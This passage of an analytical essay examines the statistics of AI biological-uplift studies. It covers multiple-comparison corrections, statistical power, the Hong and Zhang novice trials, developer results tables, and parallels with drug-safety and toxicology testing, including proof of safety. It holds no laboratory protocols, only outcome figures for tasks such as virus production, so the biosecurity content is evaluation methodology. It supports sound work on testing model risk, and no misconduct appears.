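The correction for 50 comparisons reduces statistical power more than any of the other choices or pairs of choices, and more than three times as much as using a two-sided test. The difference is even clearer in OpenAI's main analysis, which avoided the other losses of power by using one-sided tests of average scores.

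The ranking of these methods by lost power would change in a different study. With only five comparisons, the correction would leave 29% power, and a cut-off at 8 would reduce power slightly more than the correction. If the model helped only a few people but helped them greatly, the cut-off might not reduce power at all.

The losses also compound. Researchers who counted scores of at least 8, used Fisher's test and corrected for 50 comparisons would detect this medium-sized effect about 0.2% of the time, or less than once in 400 studies. Each choice is defensible, and a reviewer who checked them one at a time might well approve them all.

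## Analysis choices in later uplift studies

Two years after OpenAI's study, Hong and colleagues ran a larger trial that avoided most of the choices that make uplift hard to detect. They named one primary outcome in advance, used one-sided tests with an alpha of 0.05, and did not correct for multiple comparisons across secondary outcomes. They still found no significant difference on the primary outcome. Among novices, 5.2% of those with AI models completed the core laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

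### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to a control group with internet access and 77 to a treatment group that could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

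Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond a goal for each task, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two tasks were a warm-up with pipettes and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

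The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks, so someone who managed only two counted as a failure. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, explains that all three were required because a person who fails any one of them cannot build a virus from start to finish.

The treatment group sent the models an average of 23 prompts a day. But 40% of its members never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues counted everyone in the group they were assigned to, however little they used the models.

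### Why the primary outcome was null

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the treatment group would finish the core tasks. With a gap that wide, about 75 people per group give 90% power. The next table compares their assumptions with the results. The p-values come from one-sided Fisher's exact tests.

| Task | Planned: internet only | Planned: with models | Actual: internet only | Actual: with models | p-value |
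|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | – | – | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.290 |
| **All three core tasks** | **18.8%** | **40.4%** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.759** |

Cell culture went roughly as planned for the control group, but cloning and virus production were far harder than expected. The plan also assumed that models would help most with cloning, but participants struggled to get correct DNA sequences from them.

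Like the planners, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) were optimistic. In a companion survey, they expected completion rates of 12% and 27%. At those rates, the trial would have had about 75% power with the z-test its designers had in mind.

Only nine people finished all three tasks, five in the control group and four in the treatment group, which had access to models. Active Site notes that, with numbers this small, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people in the treatment group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

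Slightly fewer people finished with models than without, so the one-sided p-value was above 0.5 (0.759) and no choice of threshold could have made this result a significant uplift.

The trial would probably have missed a real effect unless it was large. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that it had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so an odds ratio of 2 means that models double the odds of success, which here would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The power figures probably assume a less conservative test than Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used. An exact calculation for that test gives about 24% and 59%.

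With five successes in the control group, significance at 0.05 would have required at least 13 successes in the treatment group under Fisher's test and 12 under the z-test. The choice of test therefore changed the threshold by one person. The low completion rate mattered more, because models had to raise the success rate to about two and a half times the control group's for either test to give a significant result.

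Detecting a smaller effect would have required a much larger trial. Detecting a doubling of the odds with 90% power would take about 440 people per group, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory. A trial with an easier or earlier goal would be cheaper, but it would provide less evidence about whether novices could build a virus.

The 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates ends at 2.62, so even this null result does not fit well with a fivefold improvement, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study might be designed to detect. The trial therefore offers some reassurance about a fivefold improvement, at least for untrained novices and models from mid-2025, but not about a doubling, which lies within the interval.

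### The cell culture result

Of the individual tasks, cell culture came closest to showing uplift. Among people with models, 53 of 77 succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of 76 without (55.3%). Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.059, just above the threshold.

Hong and colleagues originally preregistered a z-test, which would have made the cell culture result significant. On the same counts, the gap is 13.6 percentage points with a standard error of 7.8 points, which gives z = 1.73 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.042.

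The researchers switched from a z-test because there were too few successes for it to be reliable. They registered the new plan after the study had started but before unblinding, which is when researchers learn who was in which group, so they could not have known which result the switch would favour. The switch made uplift harder to find.

The stated reason for using Fisher's test applies much better to the other outcomes than to cell culture. Of the 153 participants, only nine completed the core tasks and 13 measured the RNA correctly, but 95 succeeded at cell culture. With numbers like that, a z-test works well and Fisher's test is stricter than necessary. The plan could have used Fisher's test only for rare outcomes, or Barnard's test for all outcomes.

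Before unblinding, the researchers also lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level. They had given participants only small amounts of DNA, and set the new mark to match what their own staff could achieve. This change could only add successes, so it partly offset the low completion rates.

The difference between the p-values of 0.059 from Fisher's test and 0.042 from the z-test means little. One more success in the treatment group would have lowered the Fisher p-value to about 0.04, and one fewer would have raised the z-test's to about 0.06, though the evidence would have been nearly the same. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 28.

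#### Four tasks and no correction

The trial's four secondary outcomes were cell culture, cloning, virus production and RNA measurement. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing all four. They argued that each reflects a distinct laboratory skill and that correction would be "overly conservative".

A Bonferroni correction would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125. Both p-values, 0.059 and 0.042, are well above that, so the choice between Fisher's test and the z-test affects statistical significance only if no correction is applied.

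That decision is reasonable for a reader interested specifically in cell culture. In Rubin's terms, the claim concerns one task, and only one test bears on it. But cell culture stands out because it had the lowest p-value of the four. If the models had no effect on any task and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be up to 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%, though Fisher's test would keep the actual rate lower. A reader who became interested in cell culture only after seeing the results should treat the result as a lead to follow up.

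Correction would have reduced statistical power here too. If models raise the success rate by 13.6 points, a z-test on groups of this size detects the gain about 53% of the time without correction and about 30% of the time after correcting for four tasks. The planners had expected a gain of 5 points on cell culture, which an uncorrected test would have detected about 15% of the time. They had chosen the sample size for the core workflow, not for the individual tasks.

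#### Counting only the people who stayed

Hong and colleagues also ran a per-protocol analysis, which includes only participants who followed the study plan, here mainly by attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions. That left 64 people in each group. In the group with models, 51 people (79.7%) succeeded at cell culture, compared with 40 (62.5%) in the group without. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.025.

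This is the only significant difference in success rates that the paper reports for a secondary outcome. It has the well-known weakness that participants decide for themselves whether to keep coming. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but if frustrated participants were more likely to leave one group than the other, the people who stayed would no longer be comparable.

The analysis shows little sign of that problem. It leaves out 12 people from the control group and 13 from the treatment group, and two of those left out of each group had succeeded at cell culture. The p-value falls mainly because these 25 people, who rarely succeeded in either group, are excluded. The analysis is also arguably closer to the case that worries people, since a determined attacker would keep turning up.

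Still, 0.025 is above 0.0125. The per-protocol analysis also gave the researchers a second set of tests on the same tasks, and they highlighted only the cell culture result because it alone differed materially from the main analysis. This is selection, even though the paper openly lists all the other per-protocol results.

#### How quickly people succeeded

A pass-or-fail outcome doesn't distinguish between success in week three and success in week eight, so Hong and colleagues also compared how long participants took. Half of the treatment group had succeeded at cell culture by about day 31, compared with day 45 for the control group. A log-rank test, which compares the groups' success over the whole period, gave a one-sided p-value of 0.012.

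This is stronger evidence than the success rates provide. The result would just remain significant after a correction for the four tasks, but not after a correction for five outcomes, with the core workflow counted as the fifth. The researchers had planned the comparison in advance but labelled it exploratory.

Hong and colleagues also cautioned against reading this comparison as a direct measure of speed. Participants could work on several tasks at once and choose which to attempt, so a group might finish cell culture earlier partly because its members concentrated on it first. In their discussion, they write that access to models "did improve cell culture performance", and the comparison supports that claim better than the success rates do.

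### Pooling the tasks after the fact

Because there were so few successes on most tasks, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the successes and failures on all five tasks together, after seeing the results. A Bayesian model starts from a prior view of how large an effect might be and updates it with the data. Theirs allowed some people to be more skilled than others and assumed that the effects on different tasks were related. This second assumption pulls estimates based on sparse data, such as the one for RNA measurement, towards the average for all tasks.

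The model estimated that access to AI would make success on a "typical" laboratory task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of any improvement. For the core workflow, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That estimate is higher than the raw ratio of 0.79 for the same outcome because the model also uses data from the tasks where people with AI did better.

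(The upper limit of 2.62 is the same as the one for the raw completion rates, but this is a coincidence.)

Pooling the data did not produce a clear result, whereas OpenAI acknowledged that the single accuracy test in its study would have been significant. A simpler check gives a similar answer. Summing the z-statistics for the four secondary tasks, with an assumed correlation of 0.3 between them, gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.12. The positive results on three tasks are too weak to make the total significant, and the negative result on cloning partly offsets them.

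The Bayesian estimate has other limits. Hong and colleagues chose their model after unblinding, by comparing how well four candidates predicted observations left out of the fit. The choice probably mattered little, because the runner-up was almost as good and all four gave broadly similar pooled estimates. Generalising to a typical task is a bigger difficulty, because the researchers had only five tasks to work from, and one was a warm-up that most people passed.

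Another analysis modelled how far each participant got through the steps of a task. The probability that AI models helped people progress ranged from 81% to 96%, depending on the task. This makes some benefit more plausible, but it isn't independent confirmation because it uses data from the same 153 people.

The different analyses broadly suggest a modest benefit, but the trial was too small to establish one. A stricter analyst would have described most of the results in the same words as Hong and colleagues.

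### A study with a much larger effect

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, found a far larger effect in a study published the same month. They also studied novices with models from mid-2025, but the tasks were on a computer. Participants answered questions about virology and molecular biology, or wrote code for jobs such as controlling laboratory robots. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

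The paper's headline claim is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The paper describes the interval as one for an odds ratio, so the figure appears to refer to the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.4-fold increase, which is still large.

The paper does not name the test behind this result, and it mentions neither a direction nor a correction for the accuracy scores. These omissions are less serious than they would be in most studies because the interval allows a rough reconstruction. On a logarithmic scale, as is usual for odds ratios, the estimate is about 5.8 standard errors from no effect, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.000000006.

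That result would remain significant after a correction for the eight sets of tasks, for 50 comparisons or for several million. Its p-value is below the threshold that geneticists use when they test a million variants at once. The analysis choices that mattered for OpenAI's result would make no difference here.

The calculation depends on the standard error being right, and there is some reason to doubt that it is. Ten people answered the questions in six of the eight sets of tasks, switching between working with and without models from one task to the next. Treating one person's answers as independent could make the interval too narrow. The researchers write that they adjusted for variability but don't explain how.

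If the true standard error were twice as large, the overall result would still survive a correction for eight comparisons. If it were three times as large, the result would narrowly miss significance in a two-sided test at 0.05, even without a correction. However, chance is unlikely to explain the results, because novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe those seven differences as significant. The exception was a long virology task for which the researchers had given participants the scientific paper they most needed, which left less for a model to add.

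A large effect may not be statistically significant. In OpenAI's formulation task, one of 25 experts without GPT-4 and four of 25 with it reached the cut-off score. The odds ratio of about 4.6 was slightly higher than in Zhang and colleagues' study, but it was not significant under any of the usual tests. Zhang and colleagues could detect an effect of similar size because they collected many answers from each person and compared people with themselves.

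#### A correction that changed nothing

Zhang and colleagues did correct for multiple comparisons in a separate analysis of how participants worked. They used language models and automated text searches to code the participants' written notes for features such as frustration, confidence and the number of sources listed. They then compared these features between the two conditions using two-sided tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

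Of the 22 features in the researchers' main table, 15 were significant at 0.05 before the correction, and all 15 remained significant after it. A Bonferroni correction for 22 comparisons would have left about six significant. The finding that people with models corrected major errors more often, which the researchers suggest may help explain the gain in accuracy, would not have been one of them.

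The milder method suits a search for possible explanations like this one.

### Conventions across studies

The table covers the three studies whose analysis choices are easiest to compare. "Not stated" means the published paper does not give the detail.

| | OpenAI | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100, in four groups of 25 | 153, in groups of 76 and 77 | 57, of whom 10 worked both with and without models |
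| Setting | Written research tasks | Physical laboratory | Questions and coding |
| Primary outcome | None named | All three core tasks | None named |
| Main test | t-test, one-sided | Fisher's exact test, one-sided | Not stated |
| Alpha before correction | Not stated, probably 0.05 | 0.05 | Not stated (95% intervals) |
| Correction | Bonferroni, number of comparisons not stated | None across the four secondary outcomes | Not stated for accuracy |
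| Main result | Not significant | Not significant | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high |

Vaccaro and colleagues' review allows a partial comparison with studies by other developers and research groups. It covers sample sizes and verdicts, but not multiple-comparison corrections or the direction of the tests. The ratio in the next table is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it, so 1 means no difference.

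| Study | Task | Participants | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Planning biological attacks | 15 teams, 4 to 6 per condition | 0.94 | Not significant |
| Meta, Llama 3, 2024 | Planning chemical or biological attacks | Not given | Not given | Not significant |
| Meta, Llama 3, 2024 | Cybersecurity challenge | 62, each in both stages | Not given | Not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Drafting bioweapons acquisition plans | Not given | 2.1 | Significant |
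| Anthropic, Claude 4 models, 2025 | Drafting bioweapons acquisition plans | Not given | 2.5 (Opus 4), 1.7 (Sonnet 4), 1.5 (Sonnet 3.7) | Significant for Opus 4 only |
| Anthropic, safeguards report, 2025 | Acquiring an infectious virus | 24, 8 per condition | Not given | Not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | Reconstructing a virus | Not given | 1.97 (Opus 4.5), 1.82 (Opus 4), 1.32 (Sonnet 3.7) | None listed |

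The 2024 studies tested long-outdated models, so they matter mainly for their methods. RAND's sample was extremely small. With five teams per condition, a one-sided test at 0.05 reliably detects only effects of about 1.6 standard deviations or more, even before any correction. Comparing teams may reduce the noise somewhat, since a team's result depends less on any one person, but each data point requires several participants.

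Each of the 62 volunteers in Meta's cybersecurity study worked both with and without the model, so the researchers could compare people with themselves. If a person's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, this design has about 99% power to detect a medium-sized effect on an average score, compared with about 63% if the same 62 people were split into two groups. The disadvantage is that people may improve with practice. If everyone works without the model first, some of the apparent uplift could come from having seen similar problems before.

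Anthropic's acquisition trials show how comparing trials by statistical significance alone can mislead. The trial in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an uplift ratio of 2.1, which was significant. A later trial of what seems to be the same model found a ratio of 1.5, which was not. Both ratios point to uplift and could easily differ by chance, particularly if the groups were small, but readers can't tell whether chance explains the difference without sample sizes or confidence intervals.

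The later trial also compared three models on the same task. A Bonferroni correction for three comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017, and readers cannot tell from the published verdicts whether the result for Opus 4 would have met it. If the models shared a control group, unusually weak performance by that group would have raised all three ratios.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend lenient corrections in uplift studies because they say strict ones, such as Bonferroni, can hide real risks. They also ask researchers to report both raw and corrected p-values, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals. The second recommendation seems more useful because it doesn't require agreement on the first. Hong and colleagues applied no correction but published the p-value for every task, so a reader who prefers Bonferroni can multiply each one by four. OpenAI left out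 the p-value for total accuracy, so readers can't make the reverse adjustment.

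## How medicine and toxicology test for harm

Drug regulators had to decide when to correct for multiple comparisons long before AI developers did. They apply corrections strictly to claims that a drug works and more leniently to signs that it does harm. Some regulators of pesticides and genetically modified crops have gone further and ask for evidence that any harm is small, because a study that finds no harm may just have been too weak to detect it.

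### Claims of benefit and signs of harm

Suppose a company tests a useless drug on ten independent measures of benefit, using the one-sided alpha of 0.025 that is usual in drug trials. The chance of at least one false positive in the drug's favour is about 22%, according to the FDA's guidance on multiple endpoints. To reduce the chance of a "false favorable conclusion", the agency expects companies to name their outcomes in advance and control the familywise error rate.

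A strict significance threshold restrains a drug company, which wants a significant result from its trial. An AI developer usually hopes for a non-significant result from an uplift study, so using the drug-trial correction there makes the developer's preferred result more likely.

Regulators treat side effects differently from benefits. ICH E9 (1998), an international guideline on clinical trial statistics that the FDA issues as guidance to companies, accepts that corrections are appropriate when researchers run formal tests on safety data, "but the Type II error is usually of more concern". A Type II error here means missing a real side effect, which exposes patients to harm from a drug they believe is safe, whereas a false claim of benefit exposes them to a useless drug.

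Drug trials are also bad at detecting side effects, because companies usually choose the sample size to detect a benefit. Suppose a trial has 1,000 people per group, and the drug raises the rate of some serious event from 1% to 1.5%. A two-sided test at 0.05 would detect the increase about 17% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 200 types of event, it would detect it about 0.4% of the time.

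ICH E9 recommends mainly descriptive statistics and confidence intervals for safety data, with p-values as a "flagging device" for differences that deserve a closer look. Companies should take the number of comparisons into account when they judge whether an effect is real, but they should report every indication of toxicity, even those that a correction makes less convincing.

*Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), from the European regulator now called the European Medicines Agency (EMA), calls correction "counterproductive for considerations of safety" when researchers use many tests to flag possible risks. It adds that p-values are of very limited value for side effects, because a substantial difference will cause concern whatever its p-value.

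Companies that want to advertise a drug's safety don't get this leniency. If a safety measure supports a claim about the drug, EMEA treats it like a measure of benefit, unless the results point towards harm. The FDA likewise applies its rules on multiple comparisons to safety outcomes that a company formally tests, and leaves other safety analyses outside the guidance. By the same logic, a developer that announces "at most a mild uplift" is making a safety claim and should have to support it, whereas an evaluator who notices a worrying gain on one task is only warning of a possible risk.

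The drug industry has objected to the European position. *Submission of comments on Guideline on multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2017), the response of the European industry federation EFPIA to a draft revision, called the statement about safety too strong. EFPIA agreed that controlling the familywise error rate could hide risks, but wanted regulators to allow control of the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the flagged results. EFPIA's members have an interest in fewer warnings about their drugs, but their objection has some merit because a false alarm can delay or block a drug that patients need.

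In *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, a set of slides on the same draft, Benda (2017) repeated that correction is counterproductive when researchers are looking for risks. The question remains open in Europe, where EMA's *Draft consolidated 3-year rolling work plan for the Methodology Working Party* (2025) lists the revision as ongoing and includes a workshop on the subject planned for 2026.

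### Screening hundreds of side effects

Researchers who look for side effects without correcting for multiple comparisons get too many leads. If a drug had no effect on any of 200 types of event, about ten would come out significant at the 0.05 level by chance. Investigating them takes time and may distract from a real problem.

Many side effects occur in groups, which helps researchers separate real signals from chance. A drug that damages the liver will usually change several blood tests at once, so a moderately low p-value for one test is more believable if related tests have also moved. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* reviews methods that use these groups, and divides the methods into procedures that control error rates and Bayesian models that estimate the size of each effect.

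One of the procedures is the double false discovery rate, which Mehrotra and Heyse of the drug company Merck proposed in 2004. Suppose a trial covers 200 types of event in 20 groups of ten. The table shows invented p-values for four liver problems and a rash. The other 195 p-values are consistent with chance.

| Event | p-value | Bonferroni | Benjamini-Hochberg on all 200 | Double false discovery rate |
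|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised liver enzyme ALT | 0.0002 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Raised liver enzyme AST | 0.004 | – | – | Flagged |
| Raised bilirubin | 0.012 | – | – | Flagged |
| Jaundice | 0.018 | – | – | Flagged |
| Rash | 0.004 | – | – | – |

The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025, which only the first result meets. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts from the same threshold and raises it by 0.00025 for each further result, but the other results still don't meet it.

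In one version of the double method, the analyst first gives each group a p-value. The smallest p-value in the liver group is 0.0002, and adjusting it for the ten events in the group gives 0.002. The analyst then applies Benjamini-Hochberg to the 20 groups, where the first threshold is 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. Only the liver group passes. Finally, the analyst applies Benjamini-Hochberg to the ten liver events alone. The first four thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, and all four liver problems pass.

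The rash has the same p-value as the raised AST, but the other skin events give it no support, so the method doesn't flag it.

A hierarchical Bayesian model uses the same idea to adjust estimates, much as Hong and colleagues' model did for laboratory tasks. Suppose each event's estimated effect has a standard error of 0.5, and the true effects within a group have a standard deviation of 0.5. The model moves each estimate halfway toward the group's average. An estimate of 0.6 rises to 0.7 in a group that averages 0.8, but falls to 0.3 in a group that averages zero.

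*The EUROmediCAT Network and Databases*, which describes a European resource for studying medicines in pregnancy, reports that these methods perform about equally well. It favours the double false discovery rate because that method is simple and works better than the ordinary false discovery rate. It describes expert review as the most important step after the statistics, in which reviewers look at the literature and consider whether there is a plausible biological mechanism.

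Researchers who screen the reports that doctors and patients submit after a drug's approval still differ in how they handle multiple comparisons. *Musculoskeletal Adverse Event Signals Associated With Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Tirzepatide* screened 270 drug-event combinations without correction and labelled every finding a hypothesis for others to test. *The real-world safety evaluation of the selective NaV1.8 inhibitor suzetrigine*, a study of a painkiller, used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for its main results and the Bonferroni correction to identify the most robust ones.

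An uplift study could use the double method by grouping its measures by task. Accuracy and completeness on acquisition, for example, could form one group, and both scores would probably rise if a model helped with acquisition. But the method helps little when the uplift appears on only one measure in a group, like the rash in the table. Uplift studies also make far fewer comparisons than a side-effect screen. With ten tests and no uplift, an uncorrected analysis produces on average one false positive every two studies, and a panel of biologists could easily review those by hand.

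### Proof of hazard and proof of safety

All the tests so far assume no harm and look for evidence against that assumption. Toxicologists call this proof of hazard. Proof of safety starts from the opposite assumption, that the harm is at least as large as some stated margin, and the data must rule that out. The statistician Irwin Bross argued in 1985 that proof of safety is much harder to obtain.

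The worked example from the beginning, with 25 people per group and a non-significant gap of 0.4 standard deviations, shows why. Suppose that an uplift of 0.5 would be dangerous. To rule it out at the 5% level, the analyst adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed gap:

0.4 + 1.645 × 0.283 ≈ 0.87.

The data are compatible with an uplift well above 0.5, so the study proves neither hazard nor safety. The observed gap would have had to be below about 0.03 to prove safety.

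The next table compares the two approaches for a dangerous model with a true uplift of 0.5 and a harmless model with no uplift. A model passes the hazard test if its result is not significant, and passes the safety test if the test rules out an uplift of 0.5.

| People per group | Dangerous model passes hazard test | Dangerous model passes safety test | Harmless model passes hazard test | Harmless model passes safety test |
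|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 74% | 5% | 95% | 26% |
| 25 | 45% | 5% | 95% | 55% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% | 95% | 97% |

Only the safety test gives the developer a reason to run a larger study, because even a harmless model will probably fail the test if the study is very small.

*The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*, a paper on genetically modified crops and the wildlife around them, argues that safety tests, also called equivalence tests, return the responsibility for running large, careful experiments to the people who want to demonstrate safety. *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*, which reports feeding trials of modified maize in rats, gives another reason to prefer these tests. Their probability of missing a difference that matters is known, while the traditional test's is not.

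The European Food Safety Authority has adopted this approach for some studies of pesticides and bees. Its *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* applies to products for which simpler assessments have not excluded a risk, so the statistical analysis starts by assuming that the pesticide is harmful. An AI developer could likewise start with written biology tests and require proof of safety only for models that do well on them.

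Null hypotheses other than zero effect aren't unusual in medicine either. The FDA notes that some vaccine trials must show at least a minimum effect, and that the null hypothesis can then incorporate that minimum.

A safety test requires someone to choose a margin, and a generous one can let a dangerous product pass. The choice is particularly hard in uplift studies. OpenAI said it didn't know how much extra access to information would meaningfully raise the risk. *A statistical assessment of differences and equivalences* objects to the phrase "proof of hazard", because many differences between a modified crop and an ordinary one are harmless. It recommends using both kinds of test and never letting either decide automatically whether a food is safe.

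Researchers should also count different participants when they test for safety. OpenAI and Hong et al. kept everyone in their assigned group, including people who hardly used the model. ICH E9 recommends this for trials meant to show that a drug works, because patients who skip their pills make the drug look weaker. It warns that the same practice is generally not conservative in trials meant to show that two treatments are equivalent.

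Suppose a model gives its users an uplift of 0.5, but 30% of the treatment group ignores it. The average uplift falls to 0.35. With 100 people per group, the chance that the dangerous model passes the safety test rises from 5% to about 28%. Excluding people who ignored the model would lose the benefit of random assignment, so ICH E9 suggests analyzing the data both with and without them, as Hong and colleagues did.

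### Who bears the risk of a weak study

Factory inspectors have long distinguished between producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a good batch, and consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a bad one. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette applied the distinction to environmental regulation. If regulators assume that a chemical is harmless until a significant result proves otherwise, the 5% threshold limits only the producer's risk, and somebody also has to check the study's power to limit the public's risk.

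*Statistical power analysis can improve fisheries research and management* (Peterman, 1990) looked at papers on fisheries and aquatic sciences that had failed to reject a null hypothesis. Of these, 98% reported neither the study's power nor its chance of missing a real effect, and 52% drew conclusions as if the null hypothesis were true. Peterman warned that missing a real effect can have serious consequences, for example when a study fails to detect that an industrial effluent is harmful.

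Peterman later connected this argument to the precautionary principle in a paper with Michael M'Gonigle. The philosopher Carl Cranor made a related argument about toxic substances, saying that regulators who wait for proof that meets research standards leave people exposed in the meantime.

The wording of official conclusions can also hide who bears the risk. Mayo (1985) asked what an FDA advisory committee meant by the double negative "no proof of unsafety". The phrase might mean that good studies had found no harm, or merely that nobody had done a study capable of finding it. In 1969, the committee openly weighed the drugs' benefits against their hazards before calling them safe. Mayo argued that such a judgement involves society's values as well as the data.

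Some critics reject the whole framework. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* argues that risk assessment is mainly about estimating how large a risk is, and that dividing substances into safe and unsafe is an outdated way to regulate them. This is a good argument for reporting the estimated uplift with its confidence interval, but a developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and somebody will bear the consequences if the estimate is too imprecise to guide that decision.

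### How far the comparison with AI goes

*What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?* (Persson, 2016) lists several conditions that justify extra precaution, including threats of severe or irreversible effects and cases where a false negative is worse than a false positive. Help with a biological attack seems to meet both of these conditions, so the regulators' reasons for worrying about missed side effects apply at least as strongly to missed uplift.

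The relaxed attitude to inconclusive drug trials doesn't carry over to AI uplift studies, because side effects that a drug trial misses can still be found once the drug is in wider use. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial that gives it to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of seeing even one case. If a million people then take the drug, there will be about 100 cases, and doctors may notice the pattern and report it. Regulators can then add a warning or withdraw the drug.

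Nobody can monitor catastrophic misuse this way. Attacks are too rare for researchers to compare their rates among people with and without a model, and the first case might be the catastrophe that the study was meant to prevent. Developers can learn who is trying to misuse a model by looking for suspicious requests, but not whether the model makes those people more likely to succeed. They can't see these requests when people run a downloaded model on their own computers.

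Drug trials also record the harm itself, such as a heart attack. An uplift study records a substitute, such as a score for a written plan, much as a toxicologist does when experimenting on rats. Researchers may measure the substitute precisely and still learn little about the real danger.

Later-phase drug trials are also often many times larger than an uplift study with 25 or 77 people per group, but ICH E9 states that even these trials generally lack the power to detect new side effects. The guideline therefore recommends combining safety data from all of a drug's trials, with a common dictionary of side effects so that the categories match.

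Uplift researchers could similarly combine studies that use the same tasks and scoring. Four studies with 25 people per group would have about 97% power to detect an uplift of 0.5, compared with 55% for one study alone, provided that the true effect was the same in each. This is more likely for a drug, which stays the same from trial to trial, than for AI models, which developers replace every few months. Combining studies of different models would answer a broader question, such as whether a generation of models helps novices, but could hide one model that helps much more than the others.

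## Setting error rates by the cost of each mistake

Drug regulators worry more about missing a side effect than about flagging a harmless one because the first mistake usually does more harm. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In Rudner's view, that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. A company checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand much more confidence than a factory checking a batch of belt buckles for defects.

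Rudner concluded that choosing a significance level was an ethical judgement, whether or not the scientist noticed making it. He wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be, before exploding the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk." Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the idea to experiments that test whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. If researchers use a strict significance level, they will more often miss a real increase in cancer, regulation will be too lax, and the public will be harmed. A looser level will produce more false positives, and industry will pay for unnecessary regulation.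 Only a better or larger experiment reduces both risks, and Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats.

### Reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. The probability that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. No single verdict suits both, so Jeffrey wanted the scientist to report the probability and let each of them decide.

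Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Jeffrey answered that scientists should no more accept that hypothesis than any other. But he admitted that his own view faced difficulties that "may be fatal", including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how probable the evidence makes a hypothesis.

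Douglas's objection is more practical. Scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. Pathologists have classified the rat livers from one influential dioxin study at least three times, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In the third round, in 1990, seven experts disagreed about some of the slides and settled those by majority vote. A pathologist who treats every borderline case as harmless makes dioxins look safer, and a regulator who sees only the final figures cannot undo that choice.

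Uplift researchers make similar choices when they set a pass mark or decide how many points to deduct for an early mistake. A probability calculated from the scores also depends on those choices.

Some philosophers think inductive risk matters only when scientists advise on policy, though *Inductive Risk*, a recent defence of the argument, takes a broader view. Inductive risk matters for uplift studies even on the narrower view, because developers use them to decide whether to release a model. Jeffrey's advice to report a probability would still improve on a bare "not significant", since readers with different stakes could each use the result. But it does not tell the developer what probability is too high for release.

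### Calculating the cheapest threshold

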